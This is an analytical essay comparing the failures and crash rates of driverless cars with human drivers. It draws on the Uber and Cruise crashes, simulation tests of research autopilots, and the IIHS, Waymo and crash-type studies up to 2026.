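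The crash therefore combined a very common human error with a software fault that has no close human counterpart. The survey behind the 94% figure recorded only one critical reason per crash. Under that rule, an investigator could reasonably have chosen driver inattention, and the statistics would not have included the software fault.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and removed the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

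### Misleading cues

A learned system can also get the right answer for a poor reason. If every bus in its training data has a single rigid body, the position of the front reliably indicates the position of the back. A network that relies on this cue will work well for rigid buses but can misjudge where the back is on a bus that bends in the middle.

In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, hit the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out from a stop and then halted, behaviour that Cruise's *Why We Do AV Recalls* describes as reasonable and predictable. Cruise traced the crash to an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move. Missy Cummings, who became a senior safety adviser at NHTSA in 2021, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the software used the dimensions of a normal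 bus to estimate where the back of the bus would be, and rejected lidar data that had detected the bus correctly.

A table of crash types would list this as an ordinary rear-end collision, but the robotaxi had good information about the bus and discarded it for a worse estimate. No number of tests with ordinary buses would have exposed the fault.

### Braking for objects that are not there

Perception software sometimes reports an obstacle on a clear road. Suppose it checks the road ten times a second and makes this mistake once in a million checks. A single car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would do so 360 times a day. Engineers can make the software wait for stronger evidence, as Uber did to an extreme with its one-second delay, but the car will then also react later to real obstacles.

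Drivers call the result phantom braking. Cummings reports that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Those cars had driver assistance, but she says self-driving cars from many manufacturers have had the problem too. She calls the cause a mystery, so some of these events may not involve imaginary objects. People also brake for shadows and plastic bags, and when a car brakes for nothing and is hit from behind, the driver behind was often following too closely. Phantom braking is therefore a less clear example of a failure unique to machines than the discarded history in Tempe.

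Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how false perceptions affect a car's driving. In one example, image software turned an insect on a rear camera into a giant fly in the car's view of its surroundings. The researchers ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without signals, and in just over half of them they corrupted the information that the perception software passed to the planner. Phantom objects, missed objects and delayed information each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Sideways errors in an object's direction also raised the odds, but another kind of position drift brought the cars closer together without significantly increasing collisions. Because the researchers chose which errors to insert, the results don't show how often real cars make them.

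### Sensitivity to small changes

A camera image contains millions of values. Changes to these values that are each too small for a person to notice can add up inside a neural network and alter its output, so two pictures that look identical to a person may get different labels. Cummings notes that a car may handle the same stretch of road quite differently at different times of day, and suggests the sun's changing angle as a possible reason. Low sun also dazzles people, so a fair test would look for changes in the car's behaviour when the lighting makes no difference to a human driver.

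The same sensitivity can affect decisions about traffic. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested LMDrive, a research autopilot, on a simulated merge with another vehicle approaching from 35 metres away. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of that vehicle. When the researchers added a second vehicle ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but the extra vehicle had not made the original manoeuvre any more dangerous. The team had earlier found that some autopilots passed a test and then failed it when the researchers rotated the whole layout on the map without changing any distance or speed.

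This lets examiners test a car without knowing the ideal response in advance. They can change something that should not matter and check whether the driving changes.

### Missing common sense

Drivers rely on much knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. A person who sees smoke, hoses and people in helmets understands that there is a fire and that the road ahead is effectively closed, even without a sign. An ADS can detect each of these objects and still fail to infer this. According to Cummings, Cruise's cars drove through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and a firefighter once had to break a car's window to get it away from a scene.

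Her other example is less clear-cut. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi started a left turn across traffic and then stopped in the middle of the junction, where an oncoming Toyota Prius hit it. Nervous human drivers also freeze halfway through a turn, but the robotaxi stopped for a different reason. Its software had predicted that the Prius would turn, which was physically impossible at the Prius's speed.

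Waymo is trying to supply some of this missing knowledge with a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem persists, and a single software fault can make every car that runs the software misinterpret a scene in the same way.

### What the Cruise car did after the collision

The most serious case of a driverless car misunderstanding its surroundings happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A woman crossing a street against the signal stopped in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The human driver of a Nissan hit her without braking, threw her into the robotaxi's path and fled. Cruise hired a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline.

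It is debatable whether a person would have avoided the second collision. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane only 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and few people can react and stop in that time. The robotaxi would have avoided her if it had braked the instant she entered its lane, but its software sent the braking command about half a second later, and the car struck her at 18.6 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing someone stranded in the next lane with a car heading towards her. The robotaxi's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility.

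The car's behaviour after the impact is much harder to compare with a person's:

- The collision-detection system misread the frontal impact as a blow to the side. By then the car's own body was largely hiding the woman from its lidar.
- A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first hitting her.
- About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again to pull over. Cruise had designed it to leave the traffic lane after some collisions and reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition.
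- The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
- One wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first impact. It might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The woman survived. Exponent concluded that a combination of errors caused the car to keep moving, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's location. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

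Remote assistance could not have prevented this. Staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Its design allowed it to move before anyone had looked at the scene.

Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. People who drive away after hitting someone, as the Nissan's driver had just done, usually know or suspect they have hit a person. The robotaxi drove on because its software no longer had a record of a person there. In Tempe, a change of label had erased a pedestrian's history. In San Francisco, the software intermittently lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her, and it did not infer that someone who had disappeared in front of the car might be under it.

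NHTSA records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that the state's reasons included a complaint that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Outsiders can learn about failures like this only if companies report the whole event. A record that ended when the car first stopped would have shown only that it braked for a woman whom another driver had thrown into its path.

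### How imitation can lead to unfamiliar situations

Imitation learning, which trains a network on recordings of human driving, can cause failures that human drivers don't have, as well as pass on human habits. People nearly always drive close to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car recovering after drifting towards the kerb. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car ends up in a position the recordings barely cover. The network's next output is then less reliable and may take the car further off course.

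Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic bound on this problem in 2010. Suppose that a drive consists of *T* decisions, and that each step has a cost between 0 (all is well) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network acts differently from the human expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Then:

expected cost of the network's driving ≤ expected cost of the expert's driving + ε*T*²

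The reasoning is simplest if ε is the same at every step. The probability that the network makes its first mistake at any particular step is then at most ε. After that mistake the car may be in a situation the expert never met, so the proof uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. A first mistake at step one can therefore add *T* to the total cost, one at step two can add *T* − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, which never exceeds ε*T*².

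For a car that makes ten decisions a second, *T* is 300 over a 30-second drive. If the car departs from the expert's choice once in 10,000 decisions, the expected extra cost is 0.03 when it always recovers immediately, but could be as high as 4.5 when it never recovers. Over a full minute, those figures become 0.06 and about 18, because doubling the length of the drive doubles the first and roughly quadruples the second.

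The bound covers the worst case, in which the car never recovers from its first mistake. Most real cars that drift slightly off-centre do get back. If the network can recover within a limited number of steps, the extra error grows roughly in proportion to *T*. Engineers can teach recovery by letting the network drive, recording the situations it gets into, and asking an expert for the right action in each. Training in simulation with rewards and penalties also exposes the network to its own mistakes.

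The bound also explains why a high score on recorded human driving is weak evidence of readiness. When engineers replay a recording and compare the network's choices with the driver's, a wrong choice doesn't change the next scene. Drift appears only when the system's own actions determine what happens next, as in an interactive simulator or on a test track.

### Eight autopilots in simulation

Li and colleagues used an interactive simulator to test eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, and the other four were end-to-end designs, which the researchers call AI autopilots. Each had to merge at a yield sign, change lanes, and cross one junction with yield signs and another with traffic lights.

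In the basic test, the autopilot had to give way to a vehicle approaching at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle stood further along its own route. The autopilot could wait, or it could go if it would reach the point where the paths met before the approaching vehicle did and could stop before hitting the stationary one. The researchers used each car's acceleration and braking to estimate the shortest distances at which going was safe. This precaution matters because many simulated tests are impossible to pass. In an earlier set of 192 simulated accidents that they cite, the other vehicles were to blame for 151.

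If a car needs four seconds to reach the point where its path meets another vehicle's, and that vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, the gap must be at least 60 metres. An autopilot that goes when the gap is 58 metres has made a borderline error. One that crosses safely with a gap of 62 metres should also manage with 80, but some autopilots passed the harder version of a test and then failed an easier one.

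| Autopilot | Design | Borderline failures, range across scenario types | Failures in easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 0.8% to 55.4% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | Modular | 16.7% to 61.2% | None reported |
| Carla | Modular | 9.0% to 47.5% | None reported |
| LGSVL | Modular | 10.5% to 58.1% | None reported |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 5.1% to 65.5% | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) |
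| MILE | End-to-end | 9.5% to 60.3% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 6.8% to 71.5% | 4.2% (merge) |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 2.5% (merge only) | 4.9% (merge) |

The ranges leave out scenario types for which the researchers reported no borderline failures. The autopilot did even worse in some of these. LGSVL, for example, failed at traffic lights from all four starting positions, regardless of the spacing of the other vehicles.

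All eight autopilots had borderline failures, which resemble human errors in judging a gap. Failures in easier cases are better evidence of machine-specific behaviour. All four end-to-end autopilots had them, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the affected scenario types, but so did the modular Apollo. People also fail at easy manoeuvres, usually because their attention lapses, but they would probably cope if they faced the same scene again. The researchers did not run these tests on human drivers, so the study cannot establish how far human and autopilot failures overlap.

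The modular autopilots were also inconsistent in how they braked. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware the difference was about 22 metres. Seven of the eight autopilots had this problem, so hand-designed software does not guarantee predictable driving.

Li and colleagues found that five of the eight autopilots passed harder cases but failed easier ones. This undermines the assumption, which engineers often make, that a system that passes the hardest cases will handle easier ones. An examiner would have to sample the easy cases too, and there are far more of those.

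Tests of simulated research systems can show that a type of failure is possible and that a particular test can expose it, but not how often commercial robotaxis fail. The percentages are shares of test cases that the researchers placed near the limit of what was safe, not of ordinary driving. Commercial cars are also trained on far more data and have extra safeguards, such as Waymo's onboard checks, which might block a dangerous merge before the car attempted it. Apollo is Baidu's open-source platform, but a fault in the version the researchers tested may not exist in Baidu's robotaxis. The next step would be for robotaxi companies to run the same tests on their own software and publish the results.

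### Does human error move to the developer?

Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that automation does not remove human error from crashes. She says developers make mistakes at the start of the chain of events, when they write the software, rather than at the end, as drivers do. Her examples include two Cruise crashes, a Pony.ai car that hit a sign and a TuSimple lorry that hit a concrete barrier. She considers software errors harder to deal with because they stay hidden until a particular situation triggers them.

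The Tempe crash supports much of this. People at Uber decided that the software would discard an object's history when its label changed, give pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and delay emergency braking. But "coding" is too narrow a description of what goes wrong. Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the Cruise crash. The system worked as built, but its design was inadequate for a person trapped under the car. In a learned network, nobody writes the faulty rule, and the developer's mistake may be choosing poor training data or deciding that the testing was sufficient.

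The argument is also too broad if it counts every such failure as human error. People design tyres and brakes too, yet the federal survey attributed failures of those parts to the vehicle. If investigators traced every fault back to whoever made or maintained the part, human error would account for nearly all crashes, and the category would no longer distinguish a drunk driver from a burst tyre.

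Cummings is right that people are often responsible for these failures, but people can cause a failure that a human driver wouldn't make. The fault in Tempe resulted from human decisions, yet it was specific to machines, because an attentive driver doesn't forget which way a pedestrian was walking when he changes his mind about what he is seeing. Engineers also chose Tesla's rolling-stop feature, but in that case human drivers do the same thing.

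Her argument is most useful as advice about where to look for faults. Reviewers can inspect a developer's decision in the design as soon as it is made, whereas they cannot inspect a driver's lapse before a crash. Before Cruise released its cars, a reviewer could have asked what the pullover manoeuvre would do if somebody was lying under the car.

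## The view that the crash rate matters more than the kind of failure

Some people argue that regulators should judge driverless cars by how many people they injure per mile, whatever the cause, because being hit is no less harmful to a pedestrian when the car makes a mistake that human drivers also make.

Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 injury crashes a year, and driverless cars would have 20 over the same distance. Fifteen of those 20 would come from faults that no attentive person has, such as losing track of which way a pedestrian was walking. Engineers should fix those faults, but keeping the cars off the road in the meantime would mean 80 more injury crashes a year. This reasoning works only if researchers have measured both rates fairly and the driverless miles replace human ones. It also treats every injury alike, regardless of who suffers it.

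### The cost of waiting

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the US policy institute RAND, gives the best-known version of the argument. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures and found none in which waiting for nearly perfect cars saved more lives in the long run.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
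| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In RAND's model, very few of the lives saved by early release are saved by the first driverless cars. Crashes killed about 37,000 people in the US in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would save about 370 lives a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would save about 26,600. Early release saves more lives in the model because much safer cars become common sooner. People take decades to switch, and the model assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on public roads. Developers also improve their software in simulation, so waiting might lead to fewer additional deaths than RAND estimated.

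RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said neither he nor his employers had influenced the research.

Supporters of the argument can now cite crash data. GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, calls for "progress, not perfection" in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) and says that officials should rely on data from millions of miles rather than a single viral video. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times compared robotaxis to a drug that works so well that researchers end the trial early because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo.

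In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier paired the surgeon's argument with an opposing one from someone who co-wrote a book on driving intelligence and thought regulators would have halted any drug trial with so many deaths. Several of Schneier's readers correctly objected that a trial compares deaths among people who take the drug with deaths among those who don't. But the analogy also raises a problem for the surgeon's argument, because researchers assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random, whereas robotaxi companies choose where their cars drive. Anyone comparing those cars with human drivers has to correct for that afterwards.

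### The 2026 IIHS study

IIHS attempted such a comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the reports companies filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024, then narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
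| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Crashes involving Waymo vehicles with no human driver | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because two companies had to report the same event. General Motors, for example, filed its own report on every Cruise crash. The researchers also removed events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

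The three authors read the narratives to decide which crashes were police-reportable. They ignored the price of the sensors, which even a light knock can damage. At least two authors had to agree on each case, and they discussed any case where this didn't happen. They counted every "maybe" as reportable, which made Waymo look worse. Of the 64 driverless crashes, 39 were "maybes".

For human drivers, the team used police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates from the same four urban areas. They left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. The rates are:

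Waymo: 64 / 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate of 1.28 was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% lower. Both rates count each vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice, and the mileage total includes both cars' miles.

Waymo's cars had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81% fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 14 crashes, and the reports on another seven had no information on whether anyone was hurt. If all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's rate would still have been about 72% lower than the human one.

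The results varied by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result means very little. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human one.

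The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is partly due to how the human crash rates were measured. Arizona drivers had to report crashes that caused more than $300 in damage, compared with $1,000 in California, which probably raised the human rate in Phoenix. The human rate for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas, so the 35% figure may understate Waymo's advantage there.

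Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers had the highest crash rate, but this didn't exaggerate the overall difference by much. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The larger uncertainty is the study's judgement about which crashes people would report. The study excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. At the overall human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so its advantage would disappear if about 139 of the 308 had been wrongly excluded. That seems unlikely, because across all companies the records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged clearly reportable and only 16% of those excluded.

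Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. If he is right about the cause, the cars are safer largely because they lack some common human failings. They could have faults of their own and still be safer, as long as those faults cause fewer crashes than the human failings would have.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's cars have driven much further since the IIHS study period, and the company's own published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

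| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo estimates that it had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 1,023 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 182.

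Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it takes its crash data from federal reports and lets anyone download the data. Kusano and colleagues described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the total was 56.7 million driverless miles.

Some of Waymo's choices make its estimate of the human crash rate higher than the IIHS study's. Waymo raises the figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be about 74% below it. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its estimate of the human rate in San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times the 1.27 that IIHS found across the wider urban area, though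 both benchmarks are reasonable. Yet Waymo's San Francisco rate, 0.67, is 47% below even the IIHS figure.

Empty cars also affect the injury rates. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Insurance claims provide a way to compare safety without interpreting crash narratives. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

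### Other companies, other roads

Every figure so far is about Waymo because it is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a comparable rate. Regulators therefore cannot yet judge most of the companies they oversee by crash rate. Companies that expect a good result have the most reason to publish, so the available record probably favours the industry. Supporters of judging by crash rates can reply that regulators should require companies to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues ask for this data, broken down by month, place and whether a person was supervising.

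Waymo's record also does not show that other companies' cars are safe. Those companies use different sensors, software and safety checks, and IIHS warns that Waymo's results may not apply to them or to places where Waymo does not yet operate. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow. Despite its record on those streets, California barred Waymo from freeways after a string of incidents, as CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reported.

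Even one company's average crash rate combines many versions of its software. Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and normally has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or three or four a week. A faulty update that doubled the rate would raise that to about seven. But seven or more would also occur by chance in about one week out of 18, so the company might need several weeks of extra injuries to be sure something was wrong. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test evidence, to decide whether each release is safe enough, and uses crash rates to check that decision afterwards. A new company has no driverless crash rate before its first release, so it needs other evidence.

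The argument from lives saved is harder to support, because most of the evidence is about injuries rather than deaths. The human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance.

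By June 2026 the expected number of fatal crashes had risen to about six. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars before then, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Arizona later that year, and a third in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. If the first two were the only ones by June, the record is encouraging, but chance would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely but can't show how many fewer.

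Robotaxis could also cancel some of the benefit by adding traffic, because they drive empty between passengers and carry some people who would otherwise have taken a train. If a robotaxi's injury-crash rate per mile is 82% lower than a human driver's, it reduces injury crashes as long as more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. Robotaxis could probably meet that condition easily in a city where most people drive, but the crash rate alone doesn't show whether they do.

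### Who bears the risk

The overall crash rate can fall while a small group becomes worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city have 1,000 injury crashes, ten of which injure wheelchair users. Driverless cars cut the other 990 to 180, but they often fail to recognise wheelchairs, and crashes that injure wheelchair users rise to 30. The total falls by 79%, while the risk to wheelchair users triples. Machine-specific failures could easily have this effect, because software may handle common objects very well and rare ones badly.

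Early data raised the worry that Waymo's cars hit cyclists more often than human drivers do, but later data eased it. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure came from only three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later figures show nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65. Publishing crash rates for each group of road users therefore helps when the group is large enough. For smaller groups, crashes may stay too rare for any rate to be reliable, and developers would need to test the cars directly, for example with wheelchairs of many shapes.

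Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, describes a machine that only matches that rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". Using a study that recorded more than 3,500 people as they drove, he estimated that people crash about 33% less often when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious than they do in general. That reduction would lower the IIHS figure for human drivers from 4.06 to about 2.7, which is still twice Waymo's. The comparison is rough because Goodall's data include many trivial bumps.

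Members of the public seem to want a much larger safety margin. Goodall reviews a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half of those asked about human drivers were willing to accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about automated vehicles were willing to accept only 0.028. No one was asked about both, so the gap doesn't reflect a conscious double standard. The survey gave people crash rates far below the real US ones, and attitudes in Tianjin may not match those elsewhere.

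People can have good reasons for wanting that margin. A pedestrian never agreed to share the street with a company's new product, and she may find it harder to anticipate a car that doesn't fail as people do. But she didn't agree to drunk drivers either, and banning robotaxis would leave her exposed to them. If the cars lower her own risk, as Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes suggests, her complaint is fairly weak. The wheelchair user in the example, who is put at greater risk to make others safer, has a much stronger complaint.

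The kind of failure can matter even to someone who cares only about how many lives are saved. Kalra warned that a backlash against a single crash could bring the industry to a halt, and she thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's and Cruise's programmes were each shut down by a single notorious crash. Neither crash was strong evidence of the company's overall crash rate, but in both the car did something that it is hard to imagine an attentive driver doing. If such failures are the ones that turn the public against driverless cars, leaving them unfixed could prevent early release from saving many of the lives it was meant to save.

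## Do the crashes look like human crashes?

We can't tell from the Uber and Cruise crashes whether robotaxis' ordinary collisions are as strange. Crash records rarely give a cause, but they usually show the type of crash: whether a car was turning, whether only one vehicle was involved, and which vehicle hit the other. Researchers can use these records to compare the types of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have.

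If driverless cars had inherited human risk-taking, they should follow too closely and hit the vehicle ahead, or take bends too fast and leave the road. If they often braked for objects that weren't there, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars.

### A comparison that needs no mileage

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead measured what share of crashes fell into each type. Calculating those shares doesn't require mileage, so the study could include every company that files reports under the Standing General Order.

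Jang started with 3,773 filings. Removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. For comparison, Jang took human crashes from the Crash Report Sampling System, a nationally representative federal sample of police-reported crashes, and kept only those in conditions where automated cars operate. The federal sample ends in 2024, so only 828 of the 2,450 incidents fell within the comparison period. In 576 of those, the automated car had no driver on board. Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each crash one of the federal crash types based on the company's account.

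Two types of crash made up a much smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the table, a value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Crash type | Driverless share relative to human share | Same, almost entirely Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle turns across another's path | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.42 |

Each range covers six versions of the comparison. Like the IIHS team, Jang had to discard crashes too minor for a police report, and tried several ways to do so. One was to keep only crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and another was to keep only those a reasonable person would have reported. The 95% confidence interval was entirely below 1 in all six versions for both groups of driverless cars.

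Other apparent differences disappeared under this treatment. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, collisions with a reversing vehicle seemed 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. But companies send a tow truck whenever a car can't carry on driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Across the full set, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. When Jang ignored tows of the automated car, no reversing crash counted as serious.

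Empty cars distort comparisons of injuries in a similar way. In one set of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger inside, 44% did. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes, although cars with passengers may also drive on different routes and at different times.

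The study covers every company, but its results mostly reflect Waymo, which had 79% of the 576 driverless incidents. The second column of results is narrower and counts a crash as driverless only if the report gives the driver type as "None". Waymo fills in the form that way, while Cruise wrote "Remote", so this column covers 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. The language model classified the crashes without access to the reports' fixed fields, such as what the car hit. Those fields identified 59 single-vehicle crashes, and the model had labeled all 59 correctly. It also gave that label to some other crashes, so correcting its errors makes the share of single-vehicle crashes even smaller.

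No fixed field shows which way the vehicles were heading, so Jang could not check the turning result directly. Jang instead calculated a ceiling by counting every crash in which either vehicle made a left turn or U-turn as a turn across the other's path. In five of the six versions, the driverless share was still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. In the sixth, which reweighted the human crashes to resemble the driverless cars' driving conditions, the ceiling was 1.24. A ceiling above 1 doesn't refute the result, but in that version the result depends on the language model's reading.

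### Which vehicle hits the other

Jang divided the number of rear-end crashes in which the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead by the number in which another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind. Among human drivers as a whole this ratio is 1, because a crash between two of them has one driver in each role. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind.

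This method is called quasi-induced exposure. It uses the vehicles that others hit as a substitute for mileage, on the assumption that a car's chance of being hit depends only on how much it drives. Suppose driverless cars do 1% of the driving in a city. They should then make up about 1% of the vehicles that others hit from behind. If they make up only 0.12% of the vehicles that do the hitting, they run into others at about 0.12 times the usual rate. More generally:

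measured ratio = *r* / *k*

Here *r* is the rate per mile at which driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead, and *k* is the rate per mile at which other vehicles hit them from behind, each divided by the corresponding rate for human drivers. The method assumes that *k* is 1. If driverless cars braked so abruptly that other vehicles rear-ended them twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, *k* would be 2, and a measured ratio of 0.12 would mean a true *r* of 0.24.

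Jang looked for signs of this problem and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car that brakes sharply for no reason may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

Waymo's published mileage allows a better check. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. This makes *r* 0.09 and *k* 0.60, which gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's. So the assumption was wrong for Waymo, but it made Waymo's cars look worse, not better. The 40% figure is also evidence against the idea that phantom braking causes many extra rear-end crashes, at least for Waymo up to 2024.

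More recent crashes follow the same pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. A couple of the crashes may have involved phantom braking. In one, Waymo wrote that the car had stopped because it detected a potential emergency vehicle nearby, but there may not have been one.

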